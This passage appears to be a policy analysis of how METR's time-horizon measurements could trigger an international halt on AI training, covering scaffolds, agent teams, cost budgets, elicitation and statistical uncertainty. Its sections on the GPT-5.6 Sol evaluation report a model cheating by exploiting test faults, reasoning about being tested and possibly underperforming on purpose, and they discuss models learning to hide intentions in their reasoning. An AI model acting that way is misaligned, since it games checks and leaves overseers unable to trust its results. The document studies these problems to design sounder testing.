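A clause with two cutoffs could require a halt when a model crosses either or only when it crosses both. Suppose the cutoffs are ten hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, which a model would reach together if its success curve had a slope of 0.6. On the February figures, Claude Opus 4.6 crossed only the first, while Claude Mythos Preview crossed both. METR added these models to its chart eleven weeks apart, so requiring both cutoffs instead of either would have delayed the halt by eleven weeks. An either-cutoff clause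 catches models that are strong at long tasks but unreliable at short ones, but a measurement error at either cutoff could trigger a halt.

The parties could also set a maximum success rate at each of several task lengths, such as 80% at eight hours, 50% at 40 hours and 20% at 200 hours. Nguyen and Fithian already plot each model's predicted success at seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, which could serve as a template. If testers used observed pass rates, they would not need a fitted curve, and negotiators could base the limits for short tasks on how much unattended work they would tolerate. But testers would need enough tasks at each length, and a 200-hour task takes a person five weeks.

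A less demanding compromise is to make only the 50% cutoff binding and require testers to publish the full set of pass rates with every result. A party that saw reliability jump on eight-hour tasks could then call for a review while the 50% horizon was still under the limit.

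## Testing a model, a system or a team of agents

A trained model by itself has no time horizon. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to generate text. It cannot open a folder, run a program or check its own work until someone connects it to a scaffold, the software that lets it do these things. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, therefore defines an agent as a model together with a scaffold. Each run also has a budget that limits the time and the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

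A published time horizon is measured for a model with a particular scaffold and budget. Before running the full suite, METR tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. If a treaty banned any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, the parties would still have to agree on the scaffold and the budget, and on whether the limit applies to the model or to whatever people build from it.

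### Three objects a clause could name

| Object | What testers would run | What could escape the test | Whom the clause would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The weights inside a scaffold that the testers choose | A better scaffold that somebody writes later | The developer and anyone else who holds a copy |
| Packaged system | The product as its provider sells it, with its own scaffold and settings | The same weights in another package, or a stronger version that the developer keeps in-house | The provider, even if it has never trained a model |
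| Team of agents | Several agents that share a job and a budget | A larger team, or one that mixes models from different developers | Whoever runs the team |

Weights are the obvious thing for a halt agreement to cover, because the halt applies to training and training produces weights. A packaged system, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is closer to what customers use, so its test result needs less interpretation. But a provider could stay under the threshold by testing a weak package, then let customers connect the same model to a stronger scaffold. A clause on teams would be the hardest to enforce, since anyone who can pay for access to a model can assemble a team of agents.

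### METR's comparison of scaffolds

METR measures most horizons with two general scaffolds of its own, and people have suspected that the developers' coding products would do much better. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with those products on the TH1.1 suite in February 2026.

ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, is a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every step, several copies propose actions, and others rate them. The agent then takes the highest-rated action. Codex is a loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a loop, but its agent can start subagents to search code or plan.

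| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Tokens per run | Share of resamples in which the developer's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For the last column, METR recalculated both horizons many times on random resamples of its results. A share of 50% is a tie. Codex had a shorter horizon than Triframe in most resamples, but not in enough to rule out chance. Earlier trials with three other models also showed no major gain from the developers' scaffolds.

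METR attributes this to people mostly using these products interactively and checking the work as it goes. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway.

Two models are a small sample, and METR thinks minor prompt changes could make the developers' scaffolds moderately better. METR also ran Codex with ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI made for that scaffold. It doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the horizon. Uncertainty of up to a factor of two may be tolerable in research on long-run trends, but with a 40-hour cutoff it could move a model from 21 hours, well under the limit, to 42, just over it.

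METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A treaty that prescribed a single scaffold would therefore favor some developers' models over others.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The choice of scaffold made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day the model launched in September 2026, reports results for Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's model and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

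| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each scaffold. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold.

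OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra show the same effect.

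Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims an even larger jump. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize has not verified the higher figure.

These percentages do not convert into hours, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns a game. METR's result probably differs from ARC Prize's because METR compared four scaffolds designed for long autonomous or semi-autonomous work, while ARC Prize keeps its Standard scaffold minimal so that every developer's model faces the same conditions. The evidence so far suggests that a test can badly understate a model's abilities if the scaffold lacks something the model depends on, and that the choice among competent scaffolds matters much less.

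Comparing rival models fairly and detecting danger call for different scaffolds. A common scaffold supports comparisons, but it understates the ability of a model whose developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning. Mixing scaffolds makes comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Those figures suggest a thirteenfold gain, but the like-for-like gain was eightfold. A trigger should use the higher result for each model, because the treaty is meant to limit what people can do with a model.

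### When an approved model crosses the cutoff

A better scaffold can take a model over a cutoff long after its training ends. Suppose testers approve a model with a 50% horizon of 30 hours under a 40-hour cutoff. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, it already succeeds on 44% of 40-hour tasks. A scaffold that raises that rate to 50% brings the model to the cutoff. For a model approved at 20 hours, the rate would have to rise from 35% to 50%.

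A model can cross the cutoff without further training. OpenAI's July gain came from changing two settings, and a customer or a volunteer can write a scaffold. A halt on training would prevent the next model, but the one that crossed the cutoff would already exist, perhaps with millions of users. A clause that also restricts research into training methods, as MIRI's draft does, would not obviously cover work on scaffolds.

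The parties would therefore need duties for existing models. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or switch off particular features. For example, it controls the hidden reasoning that Astra's Provider Adapter preserves. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run them in the new scaffold, and no one can recall them. A treaty could therefore set a lower cutoff for models that developers intend to publish.

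The margin a trigger needs depends partly on how much scaffolds are likely to lengthen horizons. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a scaffold that lengthens them by half equals about two months of ordinary progress, and one that doubles them equals 3.6 months. If gains stay in that range, setting the trigger modestly below the feared ability would allow for them. A jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would be much harder to plan for.

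### Many agents against one

METR excludes tasks that split into independent parts, which are the tasks where teams of agents help most. Forty agents can search forty databases in the time one agent needs to search one, but they gain little when each step depends on the last. Much long work, such as translating a large program, falls between these cases, because agents can divide it but must then make their pieces fit together.

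*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using 260 combinations of model, task and team with the same tools and total compute. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On planning problems in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored lower than one agent, by 39% to 70%. On web browsing, a team whose agents exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher than one agent.

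Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately before their results were combined, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. An agent at its 50% horizon succeeds half the time by definition, so if the finding carried over to METR's tasks, a team on the same budget would have a 50% horizon no longer than a single agent's, though it might do better on much longer tasks. This inference is tentative because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the right kind of team for 87% of the held-out combinations.

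The total budget explains many of the gains that earlier studies credited to teamwork. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several steps. Across three families of models, the single agent did as well or better, unless something impaired its use of the text it was working from. That exception matters for a treaty because the record of a month-long task can grow too long for one agent to process at once. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists spreading such a record across several agents among the advantages of teams, but finds the overall evidence on teams mixed.

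Larger teams can also do worse than smaller ones. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports an experiment on research tasks in which three agents running a Qwen model beat five. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, five agents pulled ahead of seven after about five tasks. Copies of one model tend to know and miss the same things. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a formula for estimating, from a small pilot, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would still help. Treaty testers could use such a pilot to decide how large a team to test.

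These results are less reassuring without a budget limit, because an operator with enough money can pay for coordination, failed attempts and checking. Some operators already spend heavily. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. At list prices, OpenAI puts daily use at $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

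### The expenditure horizon

A time-horizon test does not fully specify how much an agent may spend. METR (2026) notes that this matters little if the agent stops improving well before it has cost as much as a person, but matters a lot if it is still improving. In the February comparison, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code gained almost nothing from four times as many tokens. By July, newer models kept improving their results on some problems as they spent thousands of dollars.

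METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. Testers find it by plotting the agent's progress against its total cost, including the computing for experiments, and comparing that with what people achieve for the same money. The agent achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. For its test on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, METR set the human cost at $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

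Each of the six models could spend its $10,000 over up to five days on up to 32 H100 chips, starting from a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR reran every reported improvement at least 40 times because training times vary by chance. Two models had a horizon of zero, and the other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster, the improvement expected from a person paid that amount.

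METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, into the whole contest. A constant 16 hours per percent would imply 5,600 hours, but the early records took less work because they mostly borrowed known techniques. The agents' contributions were therefore small. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas fit to adopt but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient but doubts that a cheaper one would have changed the horizons much. The Decoder notes that METR did not test three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

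METR also argues that an agent that beats a person at $1,000 cannot double its gain by running twice, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, further spending yields little. This would limit teams of similar agents as well.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
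|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the ranking of the two models, so a treaty could not base a cutoff on this figure.

The measure also stops working if an agent's returns no longer diminish faster than people's, because the lines then never cross and there is no horizon to report. METR says that if this held across frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many definitions. A treaty could treat the loss of a horizon as a warning sign, by having testers check whether the agent still falls behind people at some large fixed budget. But METR's measure covers only agents working alone, and people who use agents as assistants may achieve more than either could separately.

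### A rule for each object

The main thing to test should be the model's weights, because the parties can attach the training halt to them directly. The clause could define a model's horizon as its horizon with the best publicly known scaffold within a stated budget. Testers would have to choose that scaffold using tasks outside the test suite, as METR does. If they ran ten scaffolds on the suite itself and took the highest result, luck alone would raise the measured horizon. The developer should also have to submit its in-house scaffold, since the best one may not be public.

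The budget for each attempt could equal the cost of paying a person to do the task. At $150 an hour, that is $6,000 for a 40-hour task. For a suite of ten tasks each at 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours, with six runs per task, testers would spend at most $2.7 million on one model. They should also publish how success changes with spending, to show whether the agent was still improving when the money ran out. Parties would need to repeat the test at fixed intervals, and sooner if a much better scaffold appeared, at least for models close to the cutoff.

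For a packaged system, testers would run the product at its strongest settings, with every tool customers can attach. The provider would have to report changes to the scaffold and rerun a short set of check tasks after each one. A large enough gain on those tasks would require a full test. The difference between OpenAI's two settings would have required one, although the weights had not changed. The rule would have to cover companies that build scaffolds around other developers' models. It would also have to let the treaty body order a model's developer to cut off those companies' access.

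A rule for teams should limit total spending, because the number of agents is easy to disguise. Triframe already runs several copies of a model at every step, so by some definitions METR's published horizon for GPT-5 is a measurement of a team. Testers would also need a separate set of tasks that agents can divide among themselves, with its own cutoff, since METR's suite leaves such tasks out. The parties could find the operators by requiring companies that sell access to models or computing to report customers whose spending passes a set amount. A threshold of $23,000 a day would already catch about a tenth of OpenAI's own researchers if the rule covered in-house use. The rule would miss operators who run published weights on their own chips, unless the treaty also required them to declare the chips.

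## Access, effort and cheating during the test

An agent that fails a task might succeed with different tools, a different prompt or more tokens. A measured time horizon is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than to an exact measurement, and improving those conditions will usually raise it. The bound is not strict, because lucky guesses, memorized answers and undetected cheating can make the horizon too long.

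A halt agreement needs an upper bound on what a model can do, so that its parties know the model is not above the cutoff. METR could not supply one for OpenAI's o1. After about ten days of access, small changes to the scaffold had improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Elicitation is the testers' term for closing the gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do.

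### What elicitation consists of

For a model that is not yet public, METR first sets up access controls and works out how the developer's interface behaves. It then chooses a scaffold and fixes faults on a small, separate development set of tasks. The 1,368 runs on TH1.1 could in theory finish in about a day, but the testing software breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some runs.

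Each run has a time and token limit, so METR checks afterward whether the model had enough tokens to show what it could do. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR calculates the horizon.

METR (2024) published guidelines for this work that sort an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

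| Kind of failure | Example | What testers may do in the real test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent refuses on ethical grounds, or does part of the job and suggests that somebody else finish it | Fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Nothing, though they should try to improve such skills on the development set beforehand |
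| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it only on the development set |

A behavioral failure counts as spurious if it recurs in the same form and an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. Testers may stop work on the development set once they have dealt with the five main causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. A third party can then read the records of the failed runs and check that testers classified each one correctly.

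METR gives three reasons for testing a model with this help instead of as the developer supplies it. Someone may steal the model, or its developer may publish it, and others can then train it further. Even if the weights stay secure, nobody can predict everything many users will get out of a model with clever prompts and tools. A developer may also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Developers would have a much stronger motive to do this under a halt agreement than they had in 2024.

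When METR published these guidelines, it had not yet used them for a full evaluation, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". They leave testers a lot of discretion. A comment under a forum post by tdko gives GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes and suggests that it could have reached 161 without spurious failures, a gain of about 18%. The same gain would bring a model measured at 34 hours to a 40-hour cutoff once such failures were fixed.

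### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had written for a trial risk report.

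METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The two had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had published its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same conditions. A treaty tester would need the right to publish its result, even if the details behind it stayed confidential.

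The measurement failed because of cheating, not limited access. On METR's ReAct scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses an approach that the task forbids. METR thinks the rate depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model.

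### Three ways to score the same runs

METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from one set of runs. The table shows METR's results alongside those for an invented agent that attempts six tasks, six times each. Without cheating, the agent passes all its runs on the 30-minute and one-hour tasks, five out of six on both the two-hour and four-hour tasks, and four out of six on the eight-hour task. It cheats on every run of the 16-hour task.

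| Treatment of cheating runs | Invented agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 7.4 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 12.5 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | about 410 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

The longest time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the shortest, even though all the estimates come from the same runs. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress. The model would be well below a 40-hour limit if cheating counted as failure, and above it under either of the other two methods.

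In the invented example, counting the agent's few cheating runs as failures pulls the fitted curve down to 50% just before eight hours. If they count as successes, the agent has no failures on its longest task. The curve then becomes nearly flat and falls to 50% only at about 410 hours, roughly 26 times the length of that task. If testers leave the runs out, they have no data beyond eight hours, and the 12.5-hour estimate is a projection. METR had the same problem when it left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, losing all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It does not consider any of its three estimates for Sol a robust measurement.

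METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is the most natural choice for research because the agent did not do the work. But when the horizon is used as a trigger, a developer that wanted a low score would benefit if its model cheated on the longest tasks, even if the model could have solved them honestly. If the developer later trained the model not to cheat, the measured horizon might jump even though the model was no more capable.

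Counting cheating as success avoids that incentive, but then a badly built task can halt AI training worldwide. The best remedy is to fix the task and rerun it, which METR's 2024 guidelines already allow for task bugs. Testers would have to do this before seeing the overall horizon, so that they can't choose repairs to get the result they want. If the model kept finding new faults, testers should publish all three readings and, if these fell on both sides of the cutoff, declare that they had no valid measurement.

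METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This is a reasonable expert judgment, but a rival state would have little reason to accept it because part of the evidence came from the model's developer.

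A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may deliberately lower its score. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It attributes this openness partly to OpenAI not training the model on the content of its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide. A low cheating rate in a treaty test would therefore be hard to interpret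 without such access.

### The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks through Anthropic's API for ten business days. It wanted to judge whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies supply the access and tokens.

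Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate gains in Opus 5.5 over Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model from earlier that month, and no sudden jump. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided. It thought the model was unlikely to automate AI research completely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the external testing as consistent with the company's own finding that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers. Anthropic found in its internal measures no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

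METR could say little more than this. It did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, which concern how closely its behavior and aims match what its developer intends. Testers who can query a finished model also learn little about how much AI sped up the research that produced it.

METR's later 11-week study inside Anthropic addressed that question directly and put progress at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the study alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The September and October findings do not flatly contradict each other, because Anthropic's criterion counts only acceleration caused by AI, METR's doubling includes other causes, and some time passed between the two. But the finding that supported Anthropic's claim to be below the threshold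 came from ten days with the model, while the one that gave Cotra grounds to think otherwise came from 11 weeks inside the company.

The comparison matters less for a trigger based only on a time horizon, because such a trigger requires no knowledge of a company's research. But METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a full horizon measurement. If a treaty also allowed only ten business days, testers could have no time left to deal with a model that behaved as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

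### A minimum standard for testing

A treaty could turn these lessons into six duties:

1. The developer gives testers its strongest version of the model, a version that does not refuse tasks, and the scaffolds it uses in-house.
2. Testers can read the model's unedited reasoning in every run. The developer declares whether it has trained the model on the content of that reasoning.
3. The treaty body sets the budget for each attempt and the minimum period of access before anyone sees the model.
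4. The treaty body publishes in advance how testers will score cheating and spurious failures.
5. A second team with the same access repeats the test and tries to raise the result.
6. Testers add a margin for improvements that others may make to the model after the test.

Companies can already produce a version of a model that does not refuse. Anthropic, for example, tested whether a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. Such a version matters for METR's suite because some of the tasks are cybersecurity exercises, which a cautious model may decline. METR expects that a small amount of further training would remove most refusals, so a horizon that counted them as failures would falsely reassure the parties. Copying such a version is dangerous, so developers will reasonably want to keep it on their own computers or in a facility they control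 jointly with the testers.

Reading the model's reasoning helps testers tell cheating from honest solutions and mistakes from refusals. But the reasoning is commercially sensitive, since a competitor could train its own model on it. Inspectors from a rival state might therefore have to read it on site.

The fixed budget, which could equal what a person would be paid to do the task, removes an easy way to lower a score. The minimum period of access matters as much, because testers who run out of time will report whatever results they have. Giving each team two weeks would take four weeks in all, during which the best horizon would grow by about 19% if it doubles every 3.6 months.

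A treaty should copy METR's rule that testers may not lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. The rule guards only against scores that are too low, which suits a trigger because developers will mostly want to stay under the cutoff. A government that expected a rival's model to be near the cutoff would want to push the score over it, so the parties also need limits on upward corrections. METR asks for specific evidence before testers exclude a high-scoring task because they think the model memorized it. The treaty could require the same before testers count a failed run as a success.

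METR already asks evaluators to sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and the second team tests that claim. If it finds such a way, the declaration was wrong and the higher result should stand. Both teams should also run the same older model, whose ability is well known, through their own procedures. If their results differ, the cause is their methods.

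### How large the margin should be

METR's guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that any safety margin they use is sufficient, but give no figure. METR has a method for predicting how much a model's score would rise with further work after training, and describes its results as "very approximate estimates". The evidence of actual gains is limited, and most of it comes from repairing or replacing the software around a model.

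| Source of improvement | Date | Gain | Measured horizon that would reach 40 hours after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing GPT-5's spurious failures | August 2025 | 1.18 times | 34 hours |
| The most METR expected from matching a GPT-5 model to OpenAI's own scaffold | February 2026 | 2 times | 20 hours |
| Changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | July 2026 | 2.9 times | No conversion to hours |

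The most recent figure is a ratio of scores on puzzle games, so it cannot be used to set a margin in hours. The two time-horizon figures come from 2025 GPT-5 models, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The twofold gain is an expert's upper guess, not a measurement.

None of these gains came from further training of the weights, which a halt on large training runs might still permit. The MIRI draft, for example, would allow a small amount of further training on existing models. Developers could use it to train a model on long tasks or correct the habits that make an agent give up early. Testers can reproduce some of these gains during elicitation, but they will have less time and money than the developer.

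A factor of two is therefore a reasonable starting point for the margin, but it could easily be too small. If the limit were 40 hours, testers would treat a model as crossing it once its measured 50% horizon reached 20 hours. Developers would lose 3.6 months of progress at the recent doubling time, and they would probably resist this because the evidence for the factor is so weak.

METR recommends comparing a projected score with the performance that agents later achieve. The parties could do this by re-testing every approved model twice a year with the newest scaffolds and further training, which would soon give them a record of how much horizons rise after approval. For models that stay on a developer's servers, the margin would then need to cover only improvements made in the six months until the next test. Published weights cannot be recalled, so their margin would have to cover every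 later improvement.

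## Deciding that a cutoff has been crossed

Parties to a halt agreement must decide whether a model has crossed the cutoff, but even a well-run test gives only an estimate with a range around it. The range is widest for the strongest models, the only ones whose results could trigger a halt. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, and its interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours around an estimate of at least 16. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy." Under a 24-hour cutoff, METR's headline figures would put both models below the limit, but either could plausibly be above it.

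### How METR builds an interval

METR uses the bootstrap, a resampling method, to estimate how far the horizon would have moved if chance had given METR a slightly different set of tasks and runs. It draws task families at random from its suite, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as it started with, so some families can come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

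TH1.1 has 79 task families, and each is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If the five long software tasks that Opus 4.6 always failed belonged to different families, at least three of the five would be missing from about a quarter of the resamples. Few failures would then remain to lower the curve at long task lengths, so the estimated horizon would be far above 12 hours.

The interval therefore mostly reflects the shortage of long tasks. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in both directions. Adding tasks should narrow the interval. In simple sampling theory, its width on a logarithmic scale is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. When METR more than doubled its long tasks for TH1.1, the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, compared with the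 2.7 times expected under that rule.

By the same rule, narrowing Mythos Preview's interval from a 6.5-fold range to a twofold one would take about seven times as many long tasks. Running the existing tasks more often would help much less, because a model usually gets the same result on a given task every time.

The resampling captures only the error that comes from the draw of tasks and runs. METR can redraw only tasks already in the suite, so the interval does not account for kinds of work the suite lacks or for tasks over 30 hours. Every resample uses the same type of curve, the same scaffold and the same rule for scoring cheating, although changing that rule alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's results over a 24-fold range. Every resample also treats each task's human completion time as exactly known.

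The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the published interval. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a line that could bend, the new estimates for some models with horizons of two to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves almost matched the old ones, which is reassuring for cutoffs of a few hours.

### The choice of curve

METR's March 2026 correction shows how a halt could depend on a line of code. A mistaken penalty on steep slopes had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. On 3 March METR made the penalty 10,000 times weaker, which removed its practical effect, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. Under a treaty with a 13-hour cutoff, the model would have been over the limit in February and under it in March without a new test.

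METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the same data. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because even people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others replaced the formula, for example with the average success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods varied by a factor of about 1.5. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

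The choice of tasks to count mattered even more for Opus 4.6. Prompts and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, so a tester could reasonably leave those out. Doing so changed most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate had gone from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized these ones. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

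### Errors in the human times

According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual timings are within about threefold of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within fourfold. If the errors are independent, averaging three successful timings puts 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at only ten.

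Even random errors in the listed task lengths bias the result near the top of the suite. Suppose many tasks truly take eight hours and a few truly take 20. Some of the eight-hour tasks will be listed at 20 hours by mistake, and they may outnumber the real 20-hour tasks. A model that solves the mislabeled tasks will seem able to do 20-hour work.

METR estimated the size of this bias in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated that trend back to zero error. The table shows the result for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected horizons are calculated from METR's corrected values and reported percentage changes.

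| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noisy human times | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The correction brings the four curves within about an hour of one another, so the choice of curve may matter less once testers have corrected the human times. METR warns against relying on these numbers. For the strongest models in general, it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

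Counting people's failed attempts raises the estimate instead. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis the increase is 28% to 47%, which would raise Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. Competent analysts working from the same runs could therefore report anything from about five hours to about 18, a gap of more than six months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Both ends are within METR's published interval, but that interval is too wide to be much help to a government deciding whether the cutoff has been crossed.

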